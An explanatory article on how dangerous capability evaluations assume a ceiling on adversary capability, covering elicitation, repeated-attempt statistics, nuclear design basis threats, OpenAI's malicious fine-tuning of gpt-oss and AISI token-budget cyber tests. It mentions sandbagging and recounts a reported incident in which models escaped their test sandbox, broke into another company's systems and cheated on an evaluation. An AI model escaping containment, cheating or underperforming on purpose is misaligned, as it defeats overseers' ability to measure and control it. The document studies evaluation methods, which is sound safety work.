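# How dangerous capability evaluations set a worst-case ceiling on what an adversary can do

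## Why an evaluation has to assume a limit on the adversary

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it by itself. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on large general-purpose models, usually before release, in areas such as computer intrusion, biological weapons and autonomous action. The results help a developer decide whether to train a model further, release it, or add stronger protections first. Several developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards.

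*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of the practice. It distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which measure what it is inclined to do. It also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its makers did not intend. Extreme harm here meant damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The rule assumes bad intentions but does not specify how capable the party with those intentions is, and the meaning of any test result depends on that.

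Suppose a team of testers spends two weeks trying to get a model to write working attack software, and fails. Anyone who concludes from this that the model is safe enough to release is assuming that no one outside will do much better than the testers did. The highest level of adversary capability that an evaluation allows for is its assumed capability ceiling. The negative result is evidence only about adversaries up to that ceiling. Evaluators do not always write the ceiling down. In this example nobody chose one, but the testers' skill, their tools and the time they spent set it by default.

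### What goes into the ceiling

A ceiling combines the ability the best elicitation can draw out of the model, the threat actor's skill and resources, and the number of attempts they can make. An evaluator can be generous about one of these and careless about another.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Prompting takes the least effort. Testers can also give the model tools, such as a debugger, or build a scaffold, a program that feeds the model its task in steps and lets it act on the results. They can train the model further on the task or let it use more computing power. If testers do too little of this, they will underestimate what the model can do, which is called under-elicitation.

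The threat actor is the person, group or state that the evaluator assumes will misuse the model, described by skill, money, time and access. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Different actors face different constraints. A good explanation of uranium enrichment brings a novice without centrifuges or fissile material hardly any closer to a weapon, but a state with scientists, industry and a civilian nuclear programme might use it to get past a technical obstacle. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. A model's uplift therefore depends on who is using it, and a figure measured on novices applies only to novices.

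The number of attempts matters because language models generate text partly at random. The same request can fail ninety-nine times and work on the hundredth, so an adversary who loses little by failing can keep trying. The quantities also affect one another, since money buys both attempts and expertise, and better elicitation makes each attempt more likely to work. Severe harm is most likely to come from the tail of a distribution, the rare, extreme cases that evaluators seldom or never observe, such as the most skilled attackers or the one attempt in a million that succeeds.

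### Success proves more than failure does

When a model completes a task, the result sets a lower bound on its capability, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) builds its case on this asymmetry. Barnett and Thiergart both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. A failure sets no upper bound in this argument because nobody has a principled method for telling whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. The score is the same whether the model lacks the ability or the prompts, tools or training were poor.

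Their main example is the performance of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In the benchmark's first results, the model exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data past the memory set aside for it. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then put the same model into a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Treating the 5% as a limit would have understated the model's success rate by a factor of twenty. The new scaffold accounts for most of the increase and the repeated attempts for the rest, so a ceiling based on the first results would have assumed too little of both.

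Even the lower bound needs care. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from the set. Barnett and Thiergart point out that performance outside it may be much higher, because the test tasks were too narrow or because attackers find approaches that the testers never tried. They add that models can pick up a skill from material they are given, without retraining (in-context learning), so a model that fails at several component skills of a dangerous task might still acquire them while attempting it.

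Taken strictly, the argument is hard to dispute, since no finite number of failures proves that an ability is absent. But people rarely wait for proof before making decisions, and a failure by a skilled team with good tools and plenty of time makes the ability less likely than a failure by one person in an afternoon. Barnett and Thiergart's position allows for this, because they deny only that a failure is strong evidence on its own. The buffer overflow figures also come from one model on one benchmark, so they don't show how large the gap usually is. It seems that a failed evaluation can still support a relative bound, which is that nobody who elicits worse than the testers will get the harmful result. In that case, the testers are the ceiling. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to draw their red lines well short of what the test scores alone would suggest. Regulators can also demand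 this safety margin, a deliberate gap between a measured result and the level treated as unacceptable.

### Misuse, and a model acting for itself

For misuse by people, the relative bound may be enough, because an ability that no human can draw out of a model does no harm through misuse. Barnett and Thiergart therefore require evaluators to be better than attackers at finding and exploiting dangerous uses, which they could be in principle. Evaluators can have means that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the right to train it further for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if someone publishes or steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because attackers can then do roughly what evaluators can. Barnett and Thiergart did not think that the evaluations of 2024 met the condition, and expected them to miss important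 routes to harm.

Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state. Governments classify what their best attackers can do, and public sources permit only limited inferences, so an evaluator who wants to cover states does not know where to set the limit. Barnett and Thiergart partly answer their own worry. While a model is no better than people at the task, a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to do the work directly than to get the model to do it. This reassurance no longer holds if the model surpasses human ability, or if it makes an attack so cheap to automate that heavy spending on elicitation is worthwhile.

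A model acting on its own doesn't need a human to elicit its abilities, so limits on human skill don't constrain it. If it is misaligned, it might use abilities that its evaluators never found. It might also underperform on purpose during the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training on a task can reveal hidden abilities when people can supply examples of good performance. They can do this for known kinds of software vulnerability, but not for attacks that nobody has thought of.

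An incident that CSIS recounts gives this worry some support. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. By OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This was not sandbagging, since the cheating was aimed at a higher score. But an isolated environment also assumes a ceiling, because it can contain models only up to some level of skill, and these models exceeded that level.

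### How much a run of failures can rule out

The asymmetry also has a mathematical form. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and take as the evaluation's estimate the most severe danger that any test detects. They assume that tests raise no false alarms. The estimate can then be right or too low, and never too high, which makes it a lower bound. How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, written r(u), the rate at which they pick up danger at level u. For a model whose true level is Y, the chance that the tests detect nothing above some lower level y is

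exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y to Y.

The chance that the tests miss everything between levels y and Y falls as the total sensitivity over those levels rises. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of missing a threshold that the model has passed by a distance d is e^(−kd), and the average estimate settles at about 1/k below the true value.

Bova and colleagues give examples that use a scale of danger from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. When the tests have a low but even sensitivity, the chance of never noticing that a model has crossed the threshold is just under 10%. (A sensitivity of 0.5 per unit reproduces this, since e^(−2.5) is about 8%.) If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the chance rises to 40%. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, it is over 80%. These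 inputs are invented for illustration, and using one scale for all dangers is a large simplification. The pattern still matters for ceilings, because a clean result is weakest where the tests are least sensitive, which is likely to be at the severe end. Bova and colleagues think a matching estimator for what a model cannot do is possible, but they leave it to future work.

A simpler calculation doesn't use the scale of danger. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. When a tester has seen only failures in n attempts, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 300 trials without a success, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%.

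What matters for an adversary is the chance of at least one success in n attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a success rate of p = 0.0001 and 10,000 attempts, that chance is about 63%. A tester who made 300 attempts with the same success rate would see no successes 97% of the time. The table combines the two formulas, on the assumption that the true success rate equals the tester's upper bound and the adversary has 1,000 attempts.

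| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Adversary's chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To be 95% confident that the adversary's chance of succeeding at least once is under 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many failed trials as the adversary has attempts (the ratio of ln 0.05 to ln 0.95). If the adversary has unlimited attempts, any success rate above zero eventually leads to a success. So an evaluator who allows for repeated attempts has to cap the number of attempts or show that the success rate is exactly zero, which trials alone cannot do.

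Both formulas assume that future attempts resemble the tested ones, with the same success rate every time and no dependence between attempts. The assumption fails if the adversary has a better scaffold, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% illustrates, or learns from each failure. Dependence between trials can also mislead the tester, because 300 runs of one prompt are poor evidence about a different prompt. The formulas can also overestimate the risk. Suppose one attack in 10,000 always works and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 0.0001. An adversary who picks one attack at random and repeats it 10,000 times has only one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, not the 63% that independent attempts would give. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, can estimate values more extreme than any in the sample, but it also assumes that the future resembles the sample.

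### The design basis threat

Statistics alone does not supply the ceiling, so someone has to choose it. In nuclear security, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a chosen ceiling in its regulations since 1979. This "design basis threat" describes the attackers whom a plant must be able to withstand with high assurance, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule, sets the level at the largest adversary against which private guards can reasonably be expected to defend. That is smaller than the largest possible attack, as *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), makes clear. A plant need not plan for anything stronger than the design basis threat. Its guards would still respond to a stronger attack, but NRC relies on police, the military and other public authorities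 to handle what the guards cannot, and it declined to draw a fixed line between the plant's responsibility and theirs. NRC expanded the threat after two incidents in 1993, one of them the World Trade Center bombing. It did so again in April 2003, in response to the attacks of September 2001, adding more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. Its staff had very little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants, so they chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells worldwide.

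GAO judged the 2003 process generally logical but objected to industry's role in it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, had argued against the vehicle bomb in the draft, partly because some sites lacked the land to keep vehicles far enough away. NRC's staff then cut the bomb to the size the association had proposed and dropped several weapons it had objected to. The commissioners who head the agency removed two more weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use. GAO said the process "created the appearance" that the changes were based on what industry found feasible to defend against rather than on the threat itself. NRC officials attributed the staff's changes to further analysis of the intelligence and to what it was reasonable to require. In the 2007 rule, NRC denied that it had set the level according to cost, which the law does not allow it to consider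 when deciding what protection is adequate. Whatever part cost played, a limit based on what private guards can handle reflects the defender's abilities at least as much as the attacker's. GAO asked for explicit criteria for deciding which threats are unreasonable for a private force to face, but NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

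## OpenAI's simulated attacker for the gpt-oss open-weight model

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI had to choose an attacker for its own product, whereas NRC had chosen one for plants that other companies run. OpenAI was about to publish gpt-oss-120b, a language model with open weights, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if an adversary altered it. They played the attacker themselves, training the finished model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

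### Why open weights call for this

A company that only sells access to a model can go back to an earlier version if an update proves harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that it was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote the paper. Users can also switch off any filters that come with an open-weight model, and no provider sees what they ask the model.

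Earlier developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker will train the refusals away. In their own experiments, the released gpt-oss scored 0% on one biology test because it declined to answer, but after further training it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

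The ceiling also has to hold for longer because nobody can recall the weights. The developer of a closed model can retest it when elicitation methods improve, and add safeguards if it proves more dangerous than first measured. The 2025 estimate for gpt-oss has to cover whatever people can do with the same weights years later.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and error by rewarding the behaviour the trainer wants. This attacker can collect specialist data on the harmful subject and has a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. But the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

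Leaving out people who could build such a model makes some sense for a decision about release, since they gain less from a free copy. But budget doesn't separate them from the assumed attacker. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, a seven-figure sum like the assumed attacker's budget. This estimate excludes failed experiments, data and salaries, so a real attempt would cost more. Still, a stronger attacker seems to differ from this one more in know-how than in money.

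OpenAI wanted to know whether the attacker could raise the model's capability to "High", a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. The simulated attacker is far more skilled than a novice, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They use this skilled attacker to estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get. The difference in skill is also realistic for an open-weight model, because one skilled person can modify it and pass it on to many unskilled people.

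### How the team trained and compared the models

In one part of the training, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. The model kept its score on a general science benchmark. They did not expect others to find this hard, since people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

The team used the rest of the training to improve the model's skills in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. They also gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player exploits a deliberately flawed system to recover hidden text. They published only an outline of the method and did not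 release the modified models.

They then compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the closed model or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts.

### The biology results

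Four main tests covered biology. The table combines the results from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% for the experts' most common answer, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
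| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 54%, with a median expert at 42% | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in protocols that are not online | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The paper's figures differ slightly from the card's because they come from a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the release version. In the card, o3 also scores highest on Tacit Knowledge. In both sets of figures, the modified model did well on written biology questions but fell short of experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

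SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four further tests, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare expert knowledge. On average the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computing power on each question by having the model answer it several times independently and taking the most common answer. On Tacit Knowledge, the only test for which they report this, taking more answers did not raise the score. Voting can remove occasional errors, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. It is also a method for people who can't tell which answer is right. An attacker who can check answers, for example by running a piece of attack code, needs only one good answer among many, so the voting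 result is no evidence about what that attacker could do.

### The cyber results

Training improved cybersecurity performance much less. On professional-level challenges that the team had kept out of the training data, the modified model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. The modified model scored three points below o3. The original model had never refused a request in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

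The team also used five cyber ranges, emulated networks in which the model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. They rated four of them easy and one medium, and expected a human professional to solve all five. Every model scored 0% without hints. (OpenAI's documents disagree about the runs with hints. The paper implies some successes, whereas the card records none.)

Zero successes here is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 per range, the calculation from the previous section puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at just under 10% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's analysis of why the model failed is better evidence. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, made poor use of hints and abandoned promising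 approaches too early.

To estimate what persistence could achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate on professional challenges. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α describes how far repeated attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones. From this curve they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%.

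OpenAI calls the estimate naive, and the formula assumes that every challenge can be solved with enough attempts. The estimate of 367 attempts is too low if some challenges can't be solved, though a better scaffold could make it too high. The main results use 16 attempts per challenge, so if the curve came from the same runs, it extrapolates to more than twenty times as many attempts.

Wallace and colleagues think 367 attempts could be feasible for a well-resourced group privately searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Open weights make the private search easier because the attacker runs the model on their own machines, where no provider can cap the number of attempts or the token budget (the amount of text the model may process on one task).

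### Does "below o3" mean "below High"?

OpenAI based its argument for release on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High capability. The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, so OpenAI reasoned that the assumed attacker would not be able to turn gpt-oss into a High-capability model.

How reassuring this is depends on how far o3 was below the High threshold. METR (2025), an outside reviewer that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described o3 as close to it. o3 had beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. A model that scores a little below o3 may therefore have a small safety margin. In July 2025 OpenAI had already treated a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

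A lot therefore depends on whether the model can find mistakes in protocols. Its failure here is more convincing than an ordinary failed test because the team had given it extra training in exactly this skill. The results on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols the model could not have seen online, support the same conclusion. This makes poor elicitation a less likely explanation for the scores, though it doesn't prove that a model that fails these tests would be of no use to a novice.

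Under-elicitation is harder to rule out in the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI describes the biology tests as run under "maximum elicitation conditions" but warns that the capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was small and incomplete, and their scaffolds were simple. Other researchers had already improved cybersecurity results by letting one program delegate parts of a task to others. A better scaffold might also reduce the model's poor time management and tendency to give up early without the model learning anything new about hacking, much as Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores. The team did try a few alternatives, including training on examples of successful attacks and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage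 points.

The team could also have continued the training that gives a model its general knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the original training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the halving, did no better in biology than its general ability would predict. They took this to suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding biology data back. But the comparison concerns only the halved datasets, and they list restoring the filtered documents among the steps that might still have helped.

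Casper and colleagues add other ways to alter a model, such as merging it with another model or removing parts of it. They consider it an open problem which modifications a worst-case estimate should include. There are too many combinations to test them all, and safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another. OpenAI tested one family of methods thoroughly, using internal training tools that few outsiders could have matched in 2025. This gave its simulated attacker some advantage over real attackers at the time, but that advantage shrinks as the methods spread.

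The estimate does not cover richer attackers. Wallace and colleagues say they want to estimate what "the most sophisticated actors" could do, but METR and OpenAI's model card describe the same assumptions as being about low-resource actors. METR notes that the assumptions also exclude an indirect route. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and publish the new weights, and a malicious actor with far less money could then build on them.

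The start-up is hypothetical, but outsiders have done large-scale specialist training on these models. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a version of the smaller gpt-oss-20b trained on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and claims that it matches GPT-5 on military tasks. That claim comes from the model's developers, who also built new test sets for it, and it doesn't directly concern biology or hacking. But the project suggests that groups other than the large AI companies can collect specialist data on this scale.

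### What the outside reviewers asked for

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a modified o4-mini, and questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. It added training data on protocol mistakes, built TroubleshootingBench and explained its assumptions about the attacker, but left estimates of the attacker's costs for later.

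OpenAI also explained why it turned down the other three urgent requests. One reviewer wanted every evaluation rerun with a scaffold that generates several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly tested this already and expected little further gain. The second request was to drop ProtocolQA, which a reviewer considered an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept the test because it gave a safety signal that the others did not. The third was to measure how far open models could fill in where closed models refuse. OpenAI said this would have shown little, because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its tests.

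In its review, METR could only propose changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days with data it could obtain, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

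By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations. It did not implement the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. This lack of disclosure seems the most serious of the criticisms, because outsiders can check that the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but without the thresholds they can't check that o3 was below them, or by how much.

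### Marginal risk

OpenAI based its case for release on marginal risk as well as the High threshold. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing technology. If an equally capable open model already exists, publishing another adds little danger. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of the biology tests, some existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

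OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. It modified gpt-oss but did not give the rival open models the same training or tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. For marginal risk, this error is on the cautious side, because it makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. It is less reassuring for absolute risk, because OpenAI did not measure the rivals' true worst case, which may be higher than every open-model score in the paper.

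The marginal risk of gpt-oss also depends on when it is measured. When the work began, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, which the modified model beat in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through and were competitive with the modified model, so the marginal risk fell within weeks even though gpt-oss itself was no safer. Test scores can also miss differences that matter to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to train further and to run. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

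Another weakness of marginal risk is that small increases add up when many developers rely on it. Suppose each new open model is two points better than the last on some dangerous task. Each developer could truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model would be twenty points better. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

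### Open-weight models since the release

Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, so by these estimates open models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. This inference is rough because the lag describes general capability and may differ for biology. But Wallace and colleagues expected something like it, writing that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

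Closed models have since improved. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a later OpenAI model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test without OpenAI's scaffold. Human experts averaged 22% on the original version of that test. If the lag between closed and open models holds, open models will reach comparable scores within about a year, and anyone will be able to train them further.

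Few developers have repeated OpenAI's exercise. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, and gpt-oss was the only one whose developer reported testing it under tampering. The others may have run such tests without publishing them. Casper and colleagues warn that without a common standard, evaluators may miss harmful capabilities and developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations. They also doubt that the cost of training will deter attackers. Undoing even a fairly resistant safeguard may take minutes and tens of dollars, far less than the budget OpenAI assumed, although it is unclear how hard the necessary data is to get. An attacker in late 2026 would probably start from a newer model than gpt-oss, and OpenAI's estimate is not an upper bound on what they could do with that model.

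## Token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can let it work on a problem for as long as they can pay for the computing power. Evaluators have to cap the time, money, steps or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used in a test. A cap keeps the test affordable and makes models easier to compare, but by setting one, evaluators assume that nobody who misuses the model will spend more than this on one attempt. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much that assumption affects the results of its own hacking tests.

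### Longer attempts and more attempts

Extra computation can go into one long attempt, in which the model explores, notices its mistakes and fixes them. It can also go into several shorter attempts, only one of which has to succeed. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, calls the long attempt serial and the short ones parallel.

Running more attempts in parallel raises the chance that at least one works but leaves each attempt's success rate the same, whereas making an attempt longer can change that rate. Suppose a task takes at least 30 million tokens. An attacker who splits 100 million tokens into forty attempts of 2.5 million will fail every time, but a single attempt with all 100 million might work. Similarly, testers who see a thousand failures at 2.5 million tokens can put a tight bound on the success rate at that budget, but they learn very little about the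 rate at 50 million.

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found something close to this in two sets of tests. The number of tokens a model needs to succeed at a given task varies fairly little between runs on a logarithmic scale, so each task has its own narrow range of budgets in which success goes from rare to common. Because these ranges differ between tasks, the average success rate over many tasks rises smoothly, in proportion to the logarithm of the budget.

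AISI calls the plot of score against budget a capability curve. If the score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats the final score as a lower bound on what the model can do. METR (2026) draws similar curves with spending on the horizontal axis, usually measured in money, though time or tokens would also work. A reader can then pick an attacker's budget and look up the score.

### The tests with larger budgets

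In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a security company, published their first results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can process 50 million tokens at once, so AISI added a tool that condenses the earlier history during each attempt.

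Models could not solve about 8% of AISI's tasks with 10 million tokens but solved them with up to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. AISI cautioned that it had run enough attempts to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses AISI's cyber data alongside new tests in other fields. The main cyber suite had 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the kind of hacking exercise that OpenAI also used on gpt-oss. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 each made five attempts at every task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models were told when they had found the right answer, which is realistic for hacking because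 an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

If the 8% figure applies to a suite of that size, it comes to only about six tasks, but those are probably among the longest. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the tokens needed rise with the time a skilled person would take. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Real intrusions tend to be long because the attacker has to chain many steps together.

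To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget and converted this into percentage points per tenfold increase. They counted anything below one point as weak growth. All ten models were above that threshold at 50 million tokens. The threshold is low, because with 355 attempts per model, two extra successes in the last doubling give a growth rate of 1.9 points, while one gives 0.94. The result shows that the models had not stopped improving, but a model could exceed the threshold with very little left to gain.

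The suite also has the fewest tasks at the difficult end. AISI uses 70 tasks for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* classes 18 of them as suitable for technical people without security experience, 8 as needing an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the other 44 as somewhere in between.

### Two hours or fourteen

AISI also reports time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The standard cap for this measure is 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes as deliberately low. The low cap keeps new models comparable with old ones and makes the newest models fail often enough for their horizons to be measured.

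In July, AISI published time horizon estimates at token caps of 2.5 million and 50 million. Raising the cap increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. An evaluator who used the lower cap without accounting for its effect would have estimated the best models' horizon at about a seventh of its length under the higher cap.

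The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI's better-known doubling time of 4.7 months also comes from the smaller budget, but it covers the whole period since late 2024, so it isn't directly comparable. A government that planned its defences from the low-budget trend would underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

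The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite as it stood in May, when the longest task took a person 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Few of those six had a measured human time. AISI also reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even at the 2.5-million-token cap, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five. These results are hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of about two hours at the same cap, which suggests that both horizon figures are rough. AISI had said in May that horizons could not be calculated without the cap. For the July estimates, it fitted the success rates with a penalty on extreme values, which can keep an estimate finite when a model hardly ever fails. The 14-hour figure probably depends on that penalty as well as on the models.

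Other groups also measure time horizons under a token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated a horizon of about three hours for two models from early 2026. That estimate assumes a 50% success rate and a budget of 2 million tokens, so it can't be compared directly with either of AISI's numbers.

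### Extending the curve

It is tempting to ask what a richer attacker would get. Suppose the horizon h grows as a power of the budget B:

h = h₀ × (B / B₀)^a.

The token budget grew by a factor of 20, from 2.5 million to 50 million, and the horizon grew by a factor of 7, so the exponent a is ln 7 / ln 20, or about 0.65. If the same exponent held for another tenfold increase, to 500 million tokens, the horizon would grow from 14 hours to 14 × 10^0.65, or about 60 hours.

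This calculation is an illustration and would make a poor forecast. A power law fits two points perfectly whatever the true shape of the curve, so the fit is no evidence that the curve follows a power law. Rounding also affects the answer, which would be 78 hours if the lower horizon were 1.5 hours instead of 2, and 53 hours if it were 2.5.

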